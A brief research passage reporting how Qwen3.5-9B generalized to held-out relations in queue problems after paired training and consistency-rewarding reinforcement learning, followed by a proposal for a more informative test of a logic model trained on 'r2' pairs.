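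Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of differently worded queue problems, leaving out the relations "in front of" and "behind". The model scored 100% on the relations it had trained on. On the two left out, it scored 54.5% on the original wording, compared with 55.6% before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct and consistent answers raised this score to 81.2%, but the model's answers to the longest problems remained inconsistent.

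A logic model trained on r2 pairs needs a similar test. Measuring its pair accuracy on new r2 pairs would leave the same doubt as Petrov's result. A more informative test would make unprovable problems provable by adding a missing fact, a change r2 never makes.
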